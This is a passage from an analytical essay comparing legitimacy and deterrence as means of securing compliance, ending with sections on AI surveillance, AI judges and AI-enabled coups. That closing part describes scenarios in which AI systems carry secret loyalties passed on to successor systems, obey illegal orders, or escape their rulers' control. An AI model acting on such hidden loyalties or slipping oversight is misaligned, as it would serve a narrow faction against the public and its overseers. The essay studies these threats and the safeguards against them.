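The test of legitimacy was also indirect, because Okamoto and colleagues varied whether the rule sounded like a command, not whether the state had a right to make it. A model that ignored the softer wording may not have inferred that the rule was binding. The description of the small fine also included a statement that enforcement was unlikely and a reference to what would happen "if we're caught". An employee who read that note from the legal department might conclude that the company did not take the rule very seriously.

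### When penalties help and when they harm

A penalty's effect seems to depend more on what it replaces than on its size. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* cites work by Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues in which frequent inspections with low fines worked better than an economically equivalent policy of rarer inspections with higher fines. In Haifa, the fine was both low and certain, but it failed because it replaced either an obligation or a vaguer, more worrying threat.

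A penalty displaces less goodwill where people had little to begin with. New York, for example, risked little by removing the license plates from the cars of diplomats who had ignored their tickets for years. A penalty also displaces less where people have no moral view about the exact rule. Feldman (2025), in *Regulatory Design, Trust, and Voluntary Compliance*, gives the example of speed limits, since few drivers feel strongly about a particular number.

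Feldman would also rely on sanctions where a violation could immediately harm others, but would rely on them less where an authority needs people to do more than the rule requires. A hospital can fine surgeons for late paperwork, but it can hardly write a rule that makes them stay to reassure a frightened patient. If the fine leads surgeons to do only what the hospital can check, patients may lose more than the hospital gains.

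The effect of a penalty on willingness also depends on how an authority introduces and uses it. Penalties are more likely to strengthen willingness if people have agreed to them, or if officials visibly use them against a few who exploit everyone else. They are more likely to weaken it if they fall unfairly on people with weak ties to the authority, or lead a willing majority to think that most of their neighbours cheat. Penalties seem to reduce overall compliance only in exceptional cases. Threats raised tax payment on average and more police reduced crime, so an authority that adds a fair and substantial penalty should usually expect more compliance, though perhaps less than if the penalty left goodwill unchanged.

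## Which is cheaper to sustain, and which lasts longer?

Tyler's claim that legitimacy makes control cheaper and longer-lasting needs two separate tests, one of cost and one of durability.

### How much enforcement willing compliance saves

The saving depends on enforcement capacity, the number of violations an authority can detect and punish in a given period. In *When Brute Force Fails*, the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman (2005) pointed out that when this number is fixed, each offender's risk of punishment falls as more people offend. The lower risk then attracts more offenders. He called this "enforcement swamping" and compared offenders to prey animals, which are safer in a herd.

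Suppose 1,000 people live in a town where breaking a certain rule is worth *g* to each of them and the fine is 10*g*. The town can punish *K* people a year. If *n* people break the rule and the town punishes *K* of them at random, each expects to lose 10*g* × *K*/*n*. Breaking the rule is therefore unprofitable when

10*g* × *K*/*n* > *g*, or *K* > *n*/10.

If everyone might break the rule, *K* must exceed 100. If 600 people comply from conviction, whatever others do, at most 400 might break it. *K* then need only exceed 40, so the town needs 60 per cent less capacity.

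The saving comes more from needing fewer officers on standby than from imposing fewer punishments. Suppose the town can punish 50 people a year and nobody obeys out of conviction. If all 1,000 people break the rule, each has a 5 per cent chance of a fine and expects to lose only half of what he gains, so the violations continue and the town issues 50 fines a year. But if everyone happens to start out obedient, a single violator is certain to be fined, so everyone keeps obeying and the town issues no fines.

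Kleiman's example has the same two outcomes. A thousand commuters can pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 ticket from a warden who can write 100 tickets a day. When they all park illegally, each faces an expected fine of $3, so nobody has a reason to change. When they all park legally, anyone who switches to parking illegally is sure to get a ticket. Kleiman thought the first outcome plausible in Boston and the second in Minneapolis.

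With 600 convinced people, the town with a capacity of 50 cannot end up like Boston. Even if the other 400 all broke the rule, each would have a 12.5 per cent chance of a fine and would expect to lose 1.25*g*. Without the convinced people, that capacity would be adequate only as long as nothing went wrong.

### Making deterrence cheaper

Better-organized enforcement might provide much the same insurance. Kleiman's parking authority could hire three more wardens, raising the risk of a ticket to 40 per cent and the expected loss to $12. Once 200 commuters gave up parking illegally, the other 800 would face a risk of 50 per cent. Eventually one warden could manage the car park alone, and the other three could move to the next car park.

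The authority could do without the extra wardens. If the original warden always started from the front, the first 100 cars would be certain to get tickets. Drivers would learn to avoid those spaces, and the warden could start further back each week until the whole car park was under control. A sign announcing the policy would speed this up.

In a later article, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman reduced the idea to two people. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one of them. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, so both violate. But if the authority announces that it will punish Al first, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too. The authority has punished nobody and needed no extra capacity. In principle it could extend the list to any number of people, since nobody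 would want to be the first violator.

An announced order of punishment would let our town control all 1,000 people with a punishment capacity far below 40, so having some people obey out of conviction would save almost no capacity. For this to work, the town would have to notice every violation, and the people on the list would have to understand the order, believe it and act on it. But Kleiman himself describes many offenders as impulsive and badly informed. People on the list could also defeat the scheme by agreeing to break the rule together. Punishing some people before others for the same act is also hard to reconcile with Tyler's requirement of neutrality, so the form of deterrence that needs the least capacity may reduce legitimacy.

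Still, a fair comparison should set legitimacy against well-run deterrence, because almost anything looks cheap beside American imprisonment. American prisons and jails held about 300,000 people in the mid-1970s and more than two million when Kleiman wrote, at a cost of some $50 billion a year. Durlauf and Nagin favour a shift from imprisonment to policing, which could probably reduce crime at no extra cost, even if nobody's opinion of the law improved.

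### What legitimacy costs

A government also has to spend money and effort if it wants people to think it legitimate. Services cost money, and fair procedures take up officials' time and let some guilty people go free. Keeping promises sometimes means forgoing revenue, as when a government has promised not to raise a tax that it later finds it could easily raise.

In the town, having 600 convinced residents reduced the required capacity by 60 punishments a year. If each unit of capacity costs €1,000 in police and court time, the town saves €60,000, or €100 per convinced resident. If keeping them convinced costs an extra €150 each in services and hearings, the town spends €90,000 to save €60,000. But residents may want the services anyway. A town that would have repaired its roads regardless pays nothing extra to convince people, whereas a ruler who cares only about revenue has to count all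 of the spending as a cost of control.

Even a well-liked authority must keep monitoring people. Feldman (2025), in *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?*, argues that a state that trusts people still has to check whether the trust is justified, which uses up part of what it saves by trusting them. He reports that between 25 and 62 per cent of players in laboratory games cooperate only if others do, so if a few people exploit a lenient regime, many others may start cheating too. This may happen even if people only imagine that cheating is common.

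Some drawbacks of each approach never appear in a government's budget. Feldman notes that under a lenient regime honest people keep bearing the burden of the rules while cheats escape it. Anxious people may do more than the rules ask, such as wearing a mask where the risk of infection is tiny. Where the state punishes less, neighbours may punish more, and public shaming has no rules of evidence and no limit on the punishment. For deterrence, Kleiman would count the suffering of prisoners and their families, and the precautions people take against crime. If a city closes its parks at midnight, few people will be mugged in them after that, but he regards the closure as a defeat for law and order.

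No study has compared the full cost of using legitimacy and deterrence to get the same behaviour from similar people. The Belgian comparison of simpler tax letters with enforcement comes closest, but it tested clearer letters rather than fairer government. The costs might be impossible to separate anyway, because much of the spending serves both purposes. A proper hearing, for example, gives the defendant a voice and also makes the court more likely to punish the right person. Kleiman thinks that an agency known to carry out its threats can change behaviour cheaply, while one known for bluffing has to punish many people before anyone believes it. Levi says something similar about promises, so a reputation for keeping one's word is valuable under either theory.

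### When the police disappear

The obvious test of durability is to remove the police. The longest such case began on 19 September 1944, when the Germans arrested the Danish police, leaving Denmark without a regular police force until the following May. The prosecutor Jørgen Trolle (1945) described what happened in Copenhagen in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"). The table gives his observations and adds whether other people were likely to know who had broken the rule.

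| Rule or offence | Would others know who did it? | After the arrest of the police |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and shop closing hours | Usually | Most people still obeyed |
| Embezzlement and ordinary fraud | Usually | No clear increase |
| False reports of lost ration coupons | Seldom | Reports of lost coupons rose sixfold |
| Theft | Seldom | Insurance claims trebled, then fell to about double |
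| Robbery | Seldom | From about 10 a month in 1943 to 219 in February 1945 |

Before September, people who reported losing their ration coupons usually paid a fine of about what the coupons would fetch on the black market, so they gained nothing by selling them and claiming a loss. Without police, the authorities could no longer collect the fines, and the reports multiplied. Some of the false reports must have come from ordinary householders who would never have robbed anyone.

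Trolle concluded that social order rests on people's respect for the law as well as on the physical power of the police. Shops closed on time, and drivers kept to the rules even though the unarmed watchmen who replaced the police ignored traffic offences. Tyler expects legitimacy to matter most when nobody is watching, but in Copenhagen obedience lasted best where other people could see it, and failed where a person could cheat in private. Trolle says few people wanted to look as if they were exploiting the situation, and members of the public stepped in to stop bad driving. The drivers may have feared their neighbours' contempt more than they respected the traffic authority.

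Andenaes (1966), in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, used Trolle's book as evidence for deterrence, but some of the figures need correcting. Andenaes wrote that thefts reported to insurers rose tenfold or more, but in Trolle's provisional figures their number only trebled. The tenfold rise probably refers to their value, since payouts rose from 35 to 50 per cent of premiums to three to six times premiums. Robberies also stopped rising while the police were still away. Excluding those Trolle thought political, there were about 159 in February and 56 in April, though the April figure was still more than five times the monthly figure for 1943.

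The occupation makes this hard to interpret. Weapons were easy to find, people were poorer, and the Germans bought stolen goods and protected some of the thieves, all of which would have raised crime even with a normal police force. But many Danes felt a duty to keep order in front of an occupying power, and may have behaved better than in peacetime. Some deterrence also survived. The courts went on passing sentences, and newspapers reported them prominently, which gave the impression, largely a bluff according to Trolle, that the authorities had crime roughly under control.

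Police strikes provide more cases, though they are mostly short. Andenaes describes the 1919 Liverpool strike, in which nearly half the force stopped work. Looting began within a day and spread to about 400 shops. By contrast, *1976 Police Strike in Finland* (Makinen and Takala, 1980) found only small increases in crime and disorder. *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) found no significant or systematic effect on reported burglary, robbery, larceny and car theft in 11 American cities.

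The largest study, Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, covered 3,597 Brazilian municipalities between 2010 and 2014. Police strikes raised the monthly homicide rate by 16 per cent on average, although some strikes lasted only a few days. If a strike lasted a week and all the extra killings happened during it, that week's rate would have risen by about 70 per cent. The army or the National Guard usually took over the patrols, so the effect of having no patrols at all might be greater.

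None of these studies measured legitimacy, so they can't show whether it explains the difference between Finland and Brazil. Makinen and Takala point to Finland's stable society and lack of organized crime, as well as the cold weather and the Winter Olympics on television. Brazil has far more inequality and drug violence, which could make a strike more dangerous whatever people think of the police.

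A week-long strike also can't show how long moral restraint would last. Andenaes suspected that if punishment disappeared, only a few people would take advantage at first, but others would follow as they saw offenders get away with it. In Copenhagen, robbery grew for five months, as Andenaes would expect, but traffic discipline held until the end.

### What remains after a crackdown or an audit

Sherman's review of 18 police crackdowns suggests that fear can keep deterring crime after the police leave. Fifteen crackdowns reduced offending at first. In most of the longer ones, the effect began to fade after a short time, sometimes while the extra police were still there. But in five cases with follow-up data, offending stayed lower well after the crackdown ended, and in two of those the after-effect lasted longer than the crackdown had.

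Both findings make sense if people are slow to learn the real risk, as drivers were in Ross's research on drink-driving. After a crackdown ends, they also take time to notice that the police have gone. Short crackdowns that move from place to place would therefore deter more crime with the same officers than long ones would.

Barnes, Williams and colleagues applied this idea to routine patrols in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*. Each day for 248 days, they randomly chose which of 15 hot spots would get a targeted patrol. The after-effect was greatest when the police stayed away for four full days. On that schedule, one patrol could cover five hot spots, visiting each every fifth day. Tyler is right that the police must keep coming back, but they may not need to do so very often.

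In Kleiman's model, a crackdown can have a more lasting effect if it is big enough to move a neighbourhood from widespread violation to widespread compliance, because a much smaller force can then keep it there. The model also explains why many crackdowns have no permanent effect. In the car park, if the three extra wardens leave while 500 people are still parking illegally, the remaining warden can ticket only one in five of them. They then expect to lose $6 instead of $10, and the drivers who had stopped parking illegally will soon start again.

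Tax audits can affect behaviour for years. Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw studied more than 53,000 random audits in Britain and found that people reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. Only those whose returns had contained errors changed what they reported. Jason DeBacker and colleagues also found a lasting effect from random audits in the United States. These effects last much longer than those of most letters from a tax office, but fear may not be the reason. Advani and colleagues think the tax authority learns from an audit what a person really earns, which makes it hard for that person to report much less the next year. The effect lasted longer for steady kinds of income, which fits that explanation. A general fear of audits would not obviously fade faster for one kind of income than for another.

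No comparable study has followed people for years after fair treatment to see whether their compliance outlasts that of people who were penalized. The closest is the six-month study by Paternoster and others that Tyler cites. So there is currently better evidence that deterrence has a lasting effect than that fair treatment does, even though durability is supposed to be the main advantage of legitimacy.

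### How authorities lose legitimacy

Legitimacy also decays, sometimes because a government has done well. Levi notes that rising expectations can make trust more brittle. This is a problem for her virtuous circle, since the better services that win support one year may become the minimum people will accept a few years later.

People can also forget what an organization did for them. More than 35 per cent of American private-sector workers belonged to trade unions in 1954, compared with 6.4 per cent in 2016. Levi attributes this partly to young workers no longer crediting unions with raising their standard of living. Hostile employers, new laws and the decline of manufacturing also reduced membership, so the figures don't measure how much legitimacy the unions lost. More generally, Levi argues that the prevailing idea of what employers and governments owe workers changed after the 1970s,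 and an institution that had justified itself by the old idea lost support without necessarily behaving any worse.

Visible unfairness does more direct damage. Evasion by the well-off, for example, set off Australia's tax revolts. Corrupt police do harm under both theories, because they lower the risk of punishment for anyone who can pay a bribe and give everyone else a reason to despise the law.

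The town shows why such a loss can be dangerous. Suppose the council relies on its 600 convinced residents and cuts its capacity to 50. A scandal then reduces their number to 450, leaving 550 people who might break the rule. If they all do, each has a 9.1 per cent chance of a fine and expects to lose 0.91*g*, which is less than the *g* gained by breaking the rule. To be safe even if everyone lost their conviction, the council would have had to keep its capacity above 100, which would have saved nothing. An authority therefore cannot take the saving from legitimacy and also keep full protection against losing it.

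The scandal may have no immediate effect. As long as each of the 550 expects the others to obey, each still has good reason to obey. The council would still see perfect compliance and might conclude that the scandal had done no harm. But if more than 500 people came to expect widespread violation, perhaps after one bad week, the town could switch to disorder almost at once.

### Regimes that rule by fear

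The economist Timur Kuran used a similar argument to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. People under a repressive government hide what they think of it, which he calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must protest openly before they will join.

In a group of ten people, the thresholds for joining a protest might be 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent of the group. The first person protests alone, which makes 10 per cent. Nobody else will join at that level, so the government looks secure. If a small grievance then lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, she joins. That makes 20 per cent, which is enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Only one person's feelings have changed. Neither the government nor its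 opponents could have predicted this, because everyone had been hiding their threshold. In a survey after the fall of the Berlin Wall, about three-quarters of East Germans said that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran's theory explains why rule by fear can end suddenly, but it doesn't imply that such rule will end soon. A government might survive for decades with thresholds like the first set. Soviet rule lasted about seventy years, and the North Korean state, founded in 1948, still exists. These cases are awkward for Beetham's view that a regime without legitimacy has only force to defend it, if that means such a regime can't last. Many elected governments that began with wide public support have fallen to coups much sooner.

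These states may not have lasted through fear alone. The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski argues that autocracies need three pillars to survive: legitimation, repression and co-optation, which means tying powerful people to the regime with offices, money and other favours. Autocracies can combine these in different ways. Some keep their people mobilized against an enemy, while others prefer them passive and rely on good economic performance for support. North Korea is the first kind, since it surrounds its people with ideology as well as informers. We can't easily tell how many North Koreans believe the ideology, because frightened people would give an interviewer the same answer as sincere believers.

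Gerschewski examined 45 autocratic regimes in East Asia. Governments choose their own mixture of methods, so even a comparison this large can't isolate what belief contributes. For example, a regime may repress people heavily because it is already in trouble, which would make repression appear to shorten its life. Nobody has compared the survival of otherwise similar regimes that differed only in whether they relied on fear or on belief.

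Co-optation matters because a government depends on other people to carry out its threats. The police strikes in Liverpool and Brazil removed the threat of punishment without changing what the public thought of the law. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the large security force there did not fire. A government may frighten most of its population for a long time, but it also needs soldiers and police who will obey an order to shoot, and it can't make all of them obey by threatening them too.

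## What the evidence implies for control exercised by or through AI

A ruler who governs by threats needs soldiers, police and clerks to carry them out. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over some or all of that work, but the consequences depend on the role it plays. Human rulers can use AI as a tool for watching and punishing people. A government can make an AI system an official that decides matters such as who gets bail. An AI could hold control in its own right, with no human able to overrule it. Researchers have studied AI as a tool and as an official, but no AI has governed a country, so any conclusion about AI rule must be inferred from evidence about human authorities.

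### Cheaper surveillance and punishment

Surveillance used to require people to stand on corners, read letters or check accounts. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, note that AI has sharply reduced the cost and labour of doing this on a large scale. They compared six systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a surveillance platform in China. They found features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. For example, police used data that the state had collected for administration, and staff ignored checks that were supposed to keep a human in charge. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*,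 also question the common assumption that AI mainly helps autocracies.

Cheap surveillance increases the certainty of getting caught, which is the best-supported part of deterrence. Feldman (2025), in *Technology, Nudges, Reputation, and Voluntary Compliance*, gives the example of Uber drivers, who are less likely to commit tax fraud than traditional taxi drivers, presumably because the app records their fares, much as an employer reports a nurse's salary. But Feldman also cites a study in which James Alm argues that technology makes evasion harder for most people and easier for a small, wealthy group. That combination could be harmful if Levi is right that willing taxpayers want to see the powerful pay too.

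However, enforcement requires punishing violations as well as detecting them. If a city's cameras record 10,000 violations a day but its courts can handle only 50, most violations will go unpunished unless the city automates punishment too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how China did something like this during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its Health Code gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling, entering a public place or leaving home.

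If coercion becomes cheap, the financial case for legitimacy weakens. Levi's greedy king gained 17,500 coins a year from 50,000 willing households, because collecting from them cost 5 per cent of the revenue instead of 40. If automation cut the 40 per cent to 10, their willingness would be worth only

50,000 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 2,500

coins a year. An honest tax service costing 50,000 coins would then take twenty years to pay for itself, instead of about three.

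The same data could also allow a state to use less coercion. Feldman discusses "differentiated trust", in which officials use people's records to decide whom they can leave alone. This resembles responsive regulation, except that officials could trust people they had never met. But the records can mislead, because they reflect where the police have looked as well as how people have behaved. If officers search one neighbourhood twice as often as another, they will find more violations there, and an algorithm using those records may keep sending them back. A good record may also come from fear, which makes it a poor guide to how someone would behave if the state stopped watching.

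### Rulers who could do without soldiers and officials

Even when costs fall, a ruler still depends on the people who do the enforcing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. Today even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to administer their policies and workers to keep the economy going, and these people can refuse. Soldiers have often declined to take part in coups, and in 1973 senior American officials resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A ruler who could replace all these people with AI systems loyal only to the ruler would no longer have to worry about refusal. Strikes would lose much of their force, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped with the takeover.

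One of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios shows how this might happen without anybody planning a coup. During a crisis, a country hurriedly replaces some of its soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots will then obey illegal orders. Alternatively, the head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to the systems they helped develop, until some that had it were used in the armed forces.

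The argument assumes that AI will surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, that robots will be able to fully replace soldiers, and that governments will put such systems into their most important institutions. No experiment could test the whole argument, but the events in Leipzig in 1989 support the claim that refusal matters. It is less certain that a democracy would let one person control so many armed machines, though competition with a rival power might make it careless.

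Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. These measures would give machines some of the reluctance human soldiers have had, and rulers would still need other people's cooperation.

### What cheap coercion leaves standing

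These arguments count against the claim that legitimacy reduces the resources needed for control. They count less strongly against three other parts of the case for legitimacy: that rulers need willing help, that they need honest information, and that some people should keep obeying when enforcement fails.

Willing help still matters even where cameras can record crimes, because a camera can't make a witness report what she heard through a wall. How much a ruler needs that help depends on what machines can do. If AI could replace most workers and do their jobs well, a ruler would be in much the same position as Beetham's slave-owners, even where the quality of work matters a great deal.

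Information is harder to replace, because frightened people hide what they think. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes research on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". The more a state represses people, the less an AI system can learn from their recorded behaviour. In an experiment using data on Chinese censorship, AI identified material to censor less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people showed their real preferences. More data did not easily solve the problem. A ruler might therefore have the least reliable information when a mistake would be most dangerous.

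Surveillance also has gaps. Feldman points out that during the pandemic, even states with intrusive contact tracing could not see what people did at home, where much of the infection took place. Governments could enforce the rules most easily outdoors, where breaking them mattered less. Feldman concludes that voluntary compliance matters most where technology has the most trouble enforcing the rules. A more intrusive state could put sensors in every home, so this limit depends partly on what people will tolerate.

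Finally, an automated system can break down, or an enemy can attack it. If nobody obeyed out of conviction, private cheating might then spread as quickly as it did in wartime Copenhagen. Tyler claims that surveillance wears away people's sense of duty, but the evidence is mixed. Feldman reports that studies of workers under algorithmic management have reached different conclusions about whether ratings and monitoring crowd out that sense of duty.

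### Would AI make authoritarian states less secure?

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can make repression cheaper, faster and more precise, at least in the short run. But they argue that it can't reliably predict who will become a threat. Any such system needs a threshold for treating someone as suspicious. A low threshold leads the state to punish and provoke innocent people, while a high one lets real opponents escape.

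The difficulty comes from how rare serious opponents are. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges 99 per cent of both groups correctly. It will catch nearly all of the threats, but it will also flag

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is then a threat. Human analysts could check the alerts, but that would bring back much of the labour that the system was supposed to save.

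Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A second AI check that was equally accurate and made independent mistakes would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people while still flagging nearly all of the threats. But two systems trained on the same distorted records would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second might achieve little. People also adapt, by inventing slang or leaving their phones at home, and local officials report whatever figures their superiors want to see.

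False alarms affect deterrence too. Becker's rule assumes that people who obey are safe. If they have a chance *q* of punishment anyway, obeying reduces the risk only from *p* to *q*, so a person obeys when

*g* < (*p* − *q*)*F*.

If the state punishes everyone it flags, with the accuracy in the example, *p* is 99 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent. The threat keeps almost all of its force, even though the state punishes 10,000 innocent people. False alarms at this rate therefore endanger a ruler more by making people angry than by removing the incentive to obey. But if nervous officials lower the threshold until *q* reaches 40 per cent, the threat loses at least 40 per cent of the force it would have if the innocent were safe.

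China's experience shows how such anger can build. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. In November, people in several cities protested against the pandemic restrictions, and on 7 December the government sharply eased them. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a cycle in which the state tightens its controls until they provoke a backlash, then suddenly loosens them. But the restrictions had lasted nearly three years, so people may have objected more to the lockdowns than to the technology that enforced them.

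AI surveillance also failed to secure obedience in Iran. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to find women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. This supports their view of surveillance, but it doesn't answer Davidson and colleagues, because robots might one day shoot protesters, and a government with loyal machines would not have needed foreign militias.

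The opposing arguments can therefore both be right, at different stages of automation. The *Journal of Democracy*'s page on Jie (Jason) Lian summarizes Lian's October 2026 article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, with the phrase "seeing is not enforcing". As long as a regime relies on human enforcers, they can shirk, defect or disobey. Better surveillance might also help a ruler watch the enforcers, but someone still has to act on what it reveals.

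Some of AI's power over people comes from exaggeration. People who believe the state sees everything will censor themselves even where nobody is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking at them. Like the drink-driving crackdowns that Ross studied, the bluff can work until people learn how small the real risk of being caught is.

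In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) raises a different worry, that autonomous AI may escape rulers' control. States are used to controlling people with sanctions, but fines and prison sentences don't deter an algorithm. Authoritarian states would be as vulnerable as democracies, and even the most ruthless dictator's usual threats might no longer work if his most important subordinates were AI systems. Veitch compares applying law to AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse. The comparison goes too far, since most of the language models that had to choose a toner supplier followed an environmental rule with no penalty attached. But they did so because of how their developers had trained them. A ruler with an AI army would therefore need to trust whoever trained it, and anyone who took control of the system could turn the whole army against the ruler at once.

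### Do people find AI judges fair?

When AI decides cases, Tyler's theory implies that people will be less willing to obey if they find its procedures unfair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether people find them unfair. Participants read about a man who asked for a refund on a damaged camera, for bail, or for a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The stories described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

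The first study had 1,710 American participants. The second had 5,086 and used only the bail story. The table shows how each feature changed the average fairness rating on a seven-point scale.

| Change | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| An outsider can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

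Hearings and clear reasoning raised the fairness ratings of human and AI judges by about the same amount, so human judges would still be rated fairer if a court offered both improvements with either kind of judge. But in the second study, the two improvements together raised ratings about as much as using an algorithm lowered them, so people thought an AI judge with both was about as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It might be useful where human officials are too busy to hold hearings, though a government could also spend the money on more officials.

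People valued a hearing even before a machine, which is a little surprising because an algorithm is not a member of the community and can hardly confirm John's standing there, as Tyler and Lind's explanation requires. Thibaut and Walker's idea that people want control fits better, though Tyler could reply that the state shows John respect by arranging the hearing. Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs explained of the gap between human and AI judges: 29 per cent for beliefs about accuracy, 27 per cent for thoroughness and only 2 per cent for voice. These estimates depend on much the same untestable assumption as Pósch's, that no unmeasured factor affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. If they are roughly right, the gap could shrink as people learn that AI makes accurate decisions.

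Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found that giving reasons specific to the case narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions, even when human officials gave the same reasons. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about a refugee's request to move, a child's daycare place and a student's application to university. For letters with no reasons or only general ones, people rated automated decisions at least 0.47 points less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale. With reasons specific to the case, such as that the daycare centres the mother had chosen were full, the gap fell to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant in the refugee and university cases.

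Chen and colleagues may have found no such narrowing because they told people only that John could work out the algorithm's reasoning, whereas Henning and Langenbach gave people the actual reason. Henning and Langenbach also tested an empty explanation, that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and even this raised fairness ratings by 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones. Thacher's worry about polite officers making doubtful stops applies here too, because an AI system could easily produce reassuring letters whether or not its decisions were sound.

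Keeping a human involved may also help AI decisions seem fair. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. People rated the AI's decision less fair than the human's, both in procedure and in how it treated those involved, but rated the joint decision about as fair as the human's. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference between human and joint decisions. Its participants also judged only a description of human involvement, rather than its quality. Sania and colleagues found that in practice users sometimes ignore safeguards meant to give humans control. A judge who approves whatever the AI recommends might make a decision seem fairer without improving it.

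People are less hostile to automated punishment when they can choose it. In a 2025 laboratory experiment, each member of a four-person group received 200 points and decided how many to put into a common project. Anyone who contributed less than the full amount then chose whether a computer or a human observer would punish them. The penalty was larger than the gain from free riding. Under one rule, someone who kept back 100 points gained 50 and then lost 95. Players who had broken the rule tended to prefer the computer when the violation was serious and the penalty uncertain. They may have expected a person to be angry with them.

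The players rated human and computer punishment as about equally fair, except when the observer could choose between a mild and a severe penalty and chose the mild one. They thought this fairer than when the computer happened to impose the mild penalty, apparently because somebody had decided to be lenient. However, players rated only the punisher they had chosen, and those who chose the computer may have been the people who minded it least, so the experiment is a weaker test of fairness than one that assigns the punisher at random.

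### From fairness ratings to obedience

Almost all of this evidence consists of ratings. Chen and colleagues, Henning and Langenbach, and Demir and colleagues all asked people to judge somebody else's case, and none measured whether anyone obeyed a decision. The public goods game did measure behaviour. Average contributions ranged from about 159 to 166 points out of 200 across its three versions and did not differ significantly. But every version let players choose their punisher, so the game could not show whether people contribute more under a human or a machine.

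Tyler's surveys allow a rough guess at what the gap in ratings might mean for obedience. The figures that Chen and colleagues report imply that fairness ratings in their second study had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Their gap of 0.58 points is therefore about a third of a standard deviation. If a real change in procedural justice of that size worked through perceived legitimacy as strongly as in Tyler's New York survey, compliance would fall by about

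0.33 × 0.35 × 0.13 ≈ 0.015

standard deviations, which is almost nothing. In Tyler and Huo's Californian study, however, procedural justice had a coefficient of 0.69 for willingly accepting a decision, which would imply a fall of about 0.23. Both calculations assume that the links are causal, and they combine surveys about different authorities. For what they are worth, they suggest that AI judges would lead to more complaints and appeals long before they led to open disobedience.

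A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A city could randomly assign appeals against parking fines to a human or an AI adjudicator, tell each driver which one had decided, and record who paid on time. To separate the effect of the adjudicator from the effect of winning, researchers would need to compare cases in which the human and the AI would have reached the same decision. They could also follow the drivers for a few years to see whether losing an appeal decided by AI rather than by a human made them park illegally more often.

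### Making AI authority legitimate

Accuracy and safety may not be enough to make people accept an AI's authority. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. A perfectly aligned system could still face a crisis of legitimacy if the public asked who had given it the right to decide. Abiri compares this with social media platforms, which let far more people speak and organize, yet many of those people questioned why a few companies should set the rules. Levi similarly distinguishes trustworthiness from legitimacy.

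Abiri proposes three principles. "Integration" means making the rules for AI in institutions that the public already sees as authoritative, such as a legislature. "Familiarity" means presenting the rules and the reasons for decisions in forms that people in the society recognize. "Contestation" means letting people challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer who can correct both the decision and the rule behind it. When a system is too complex for each decision to be explained, Abiri would have its operator publish stable principles, explain important decisions in short letters, and offer a predictable route for review.

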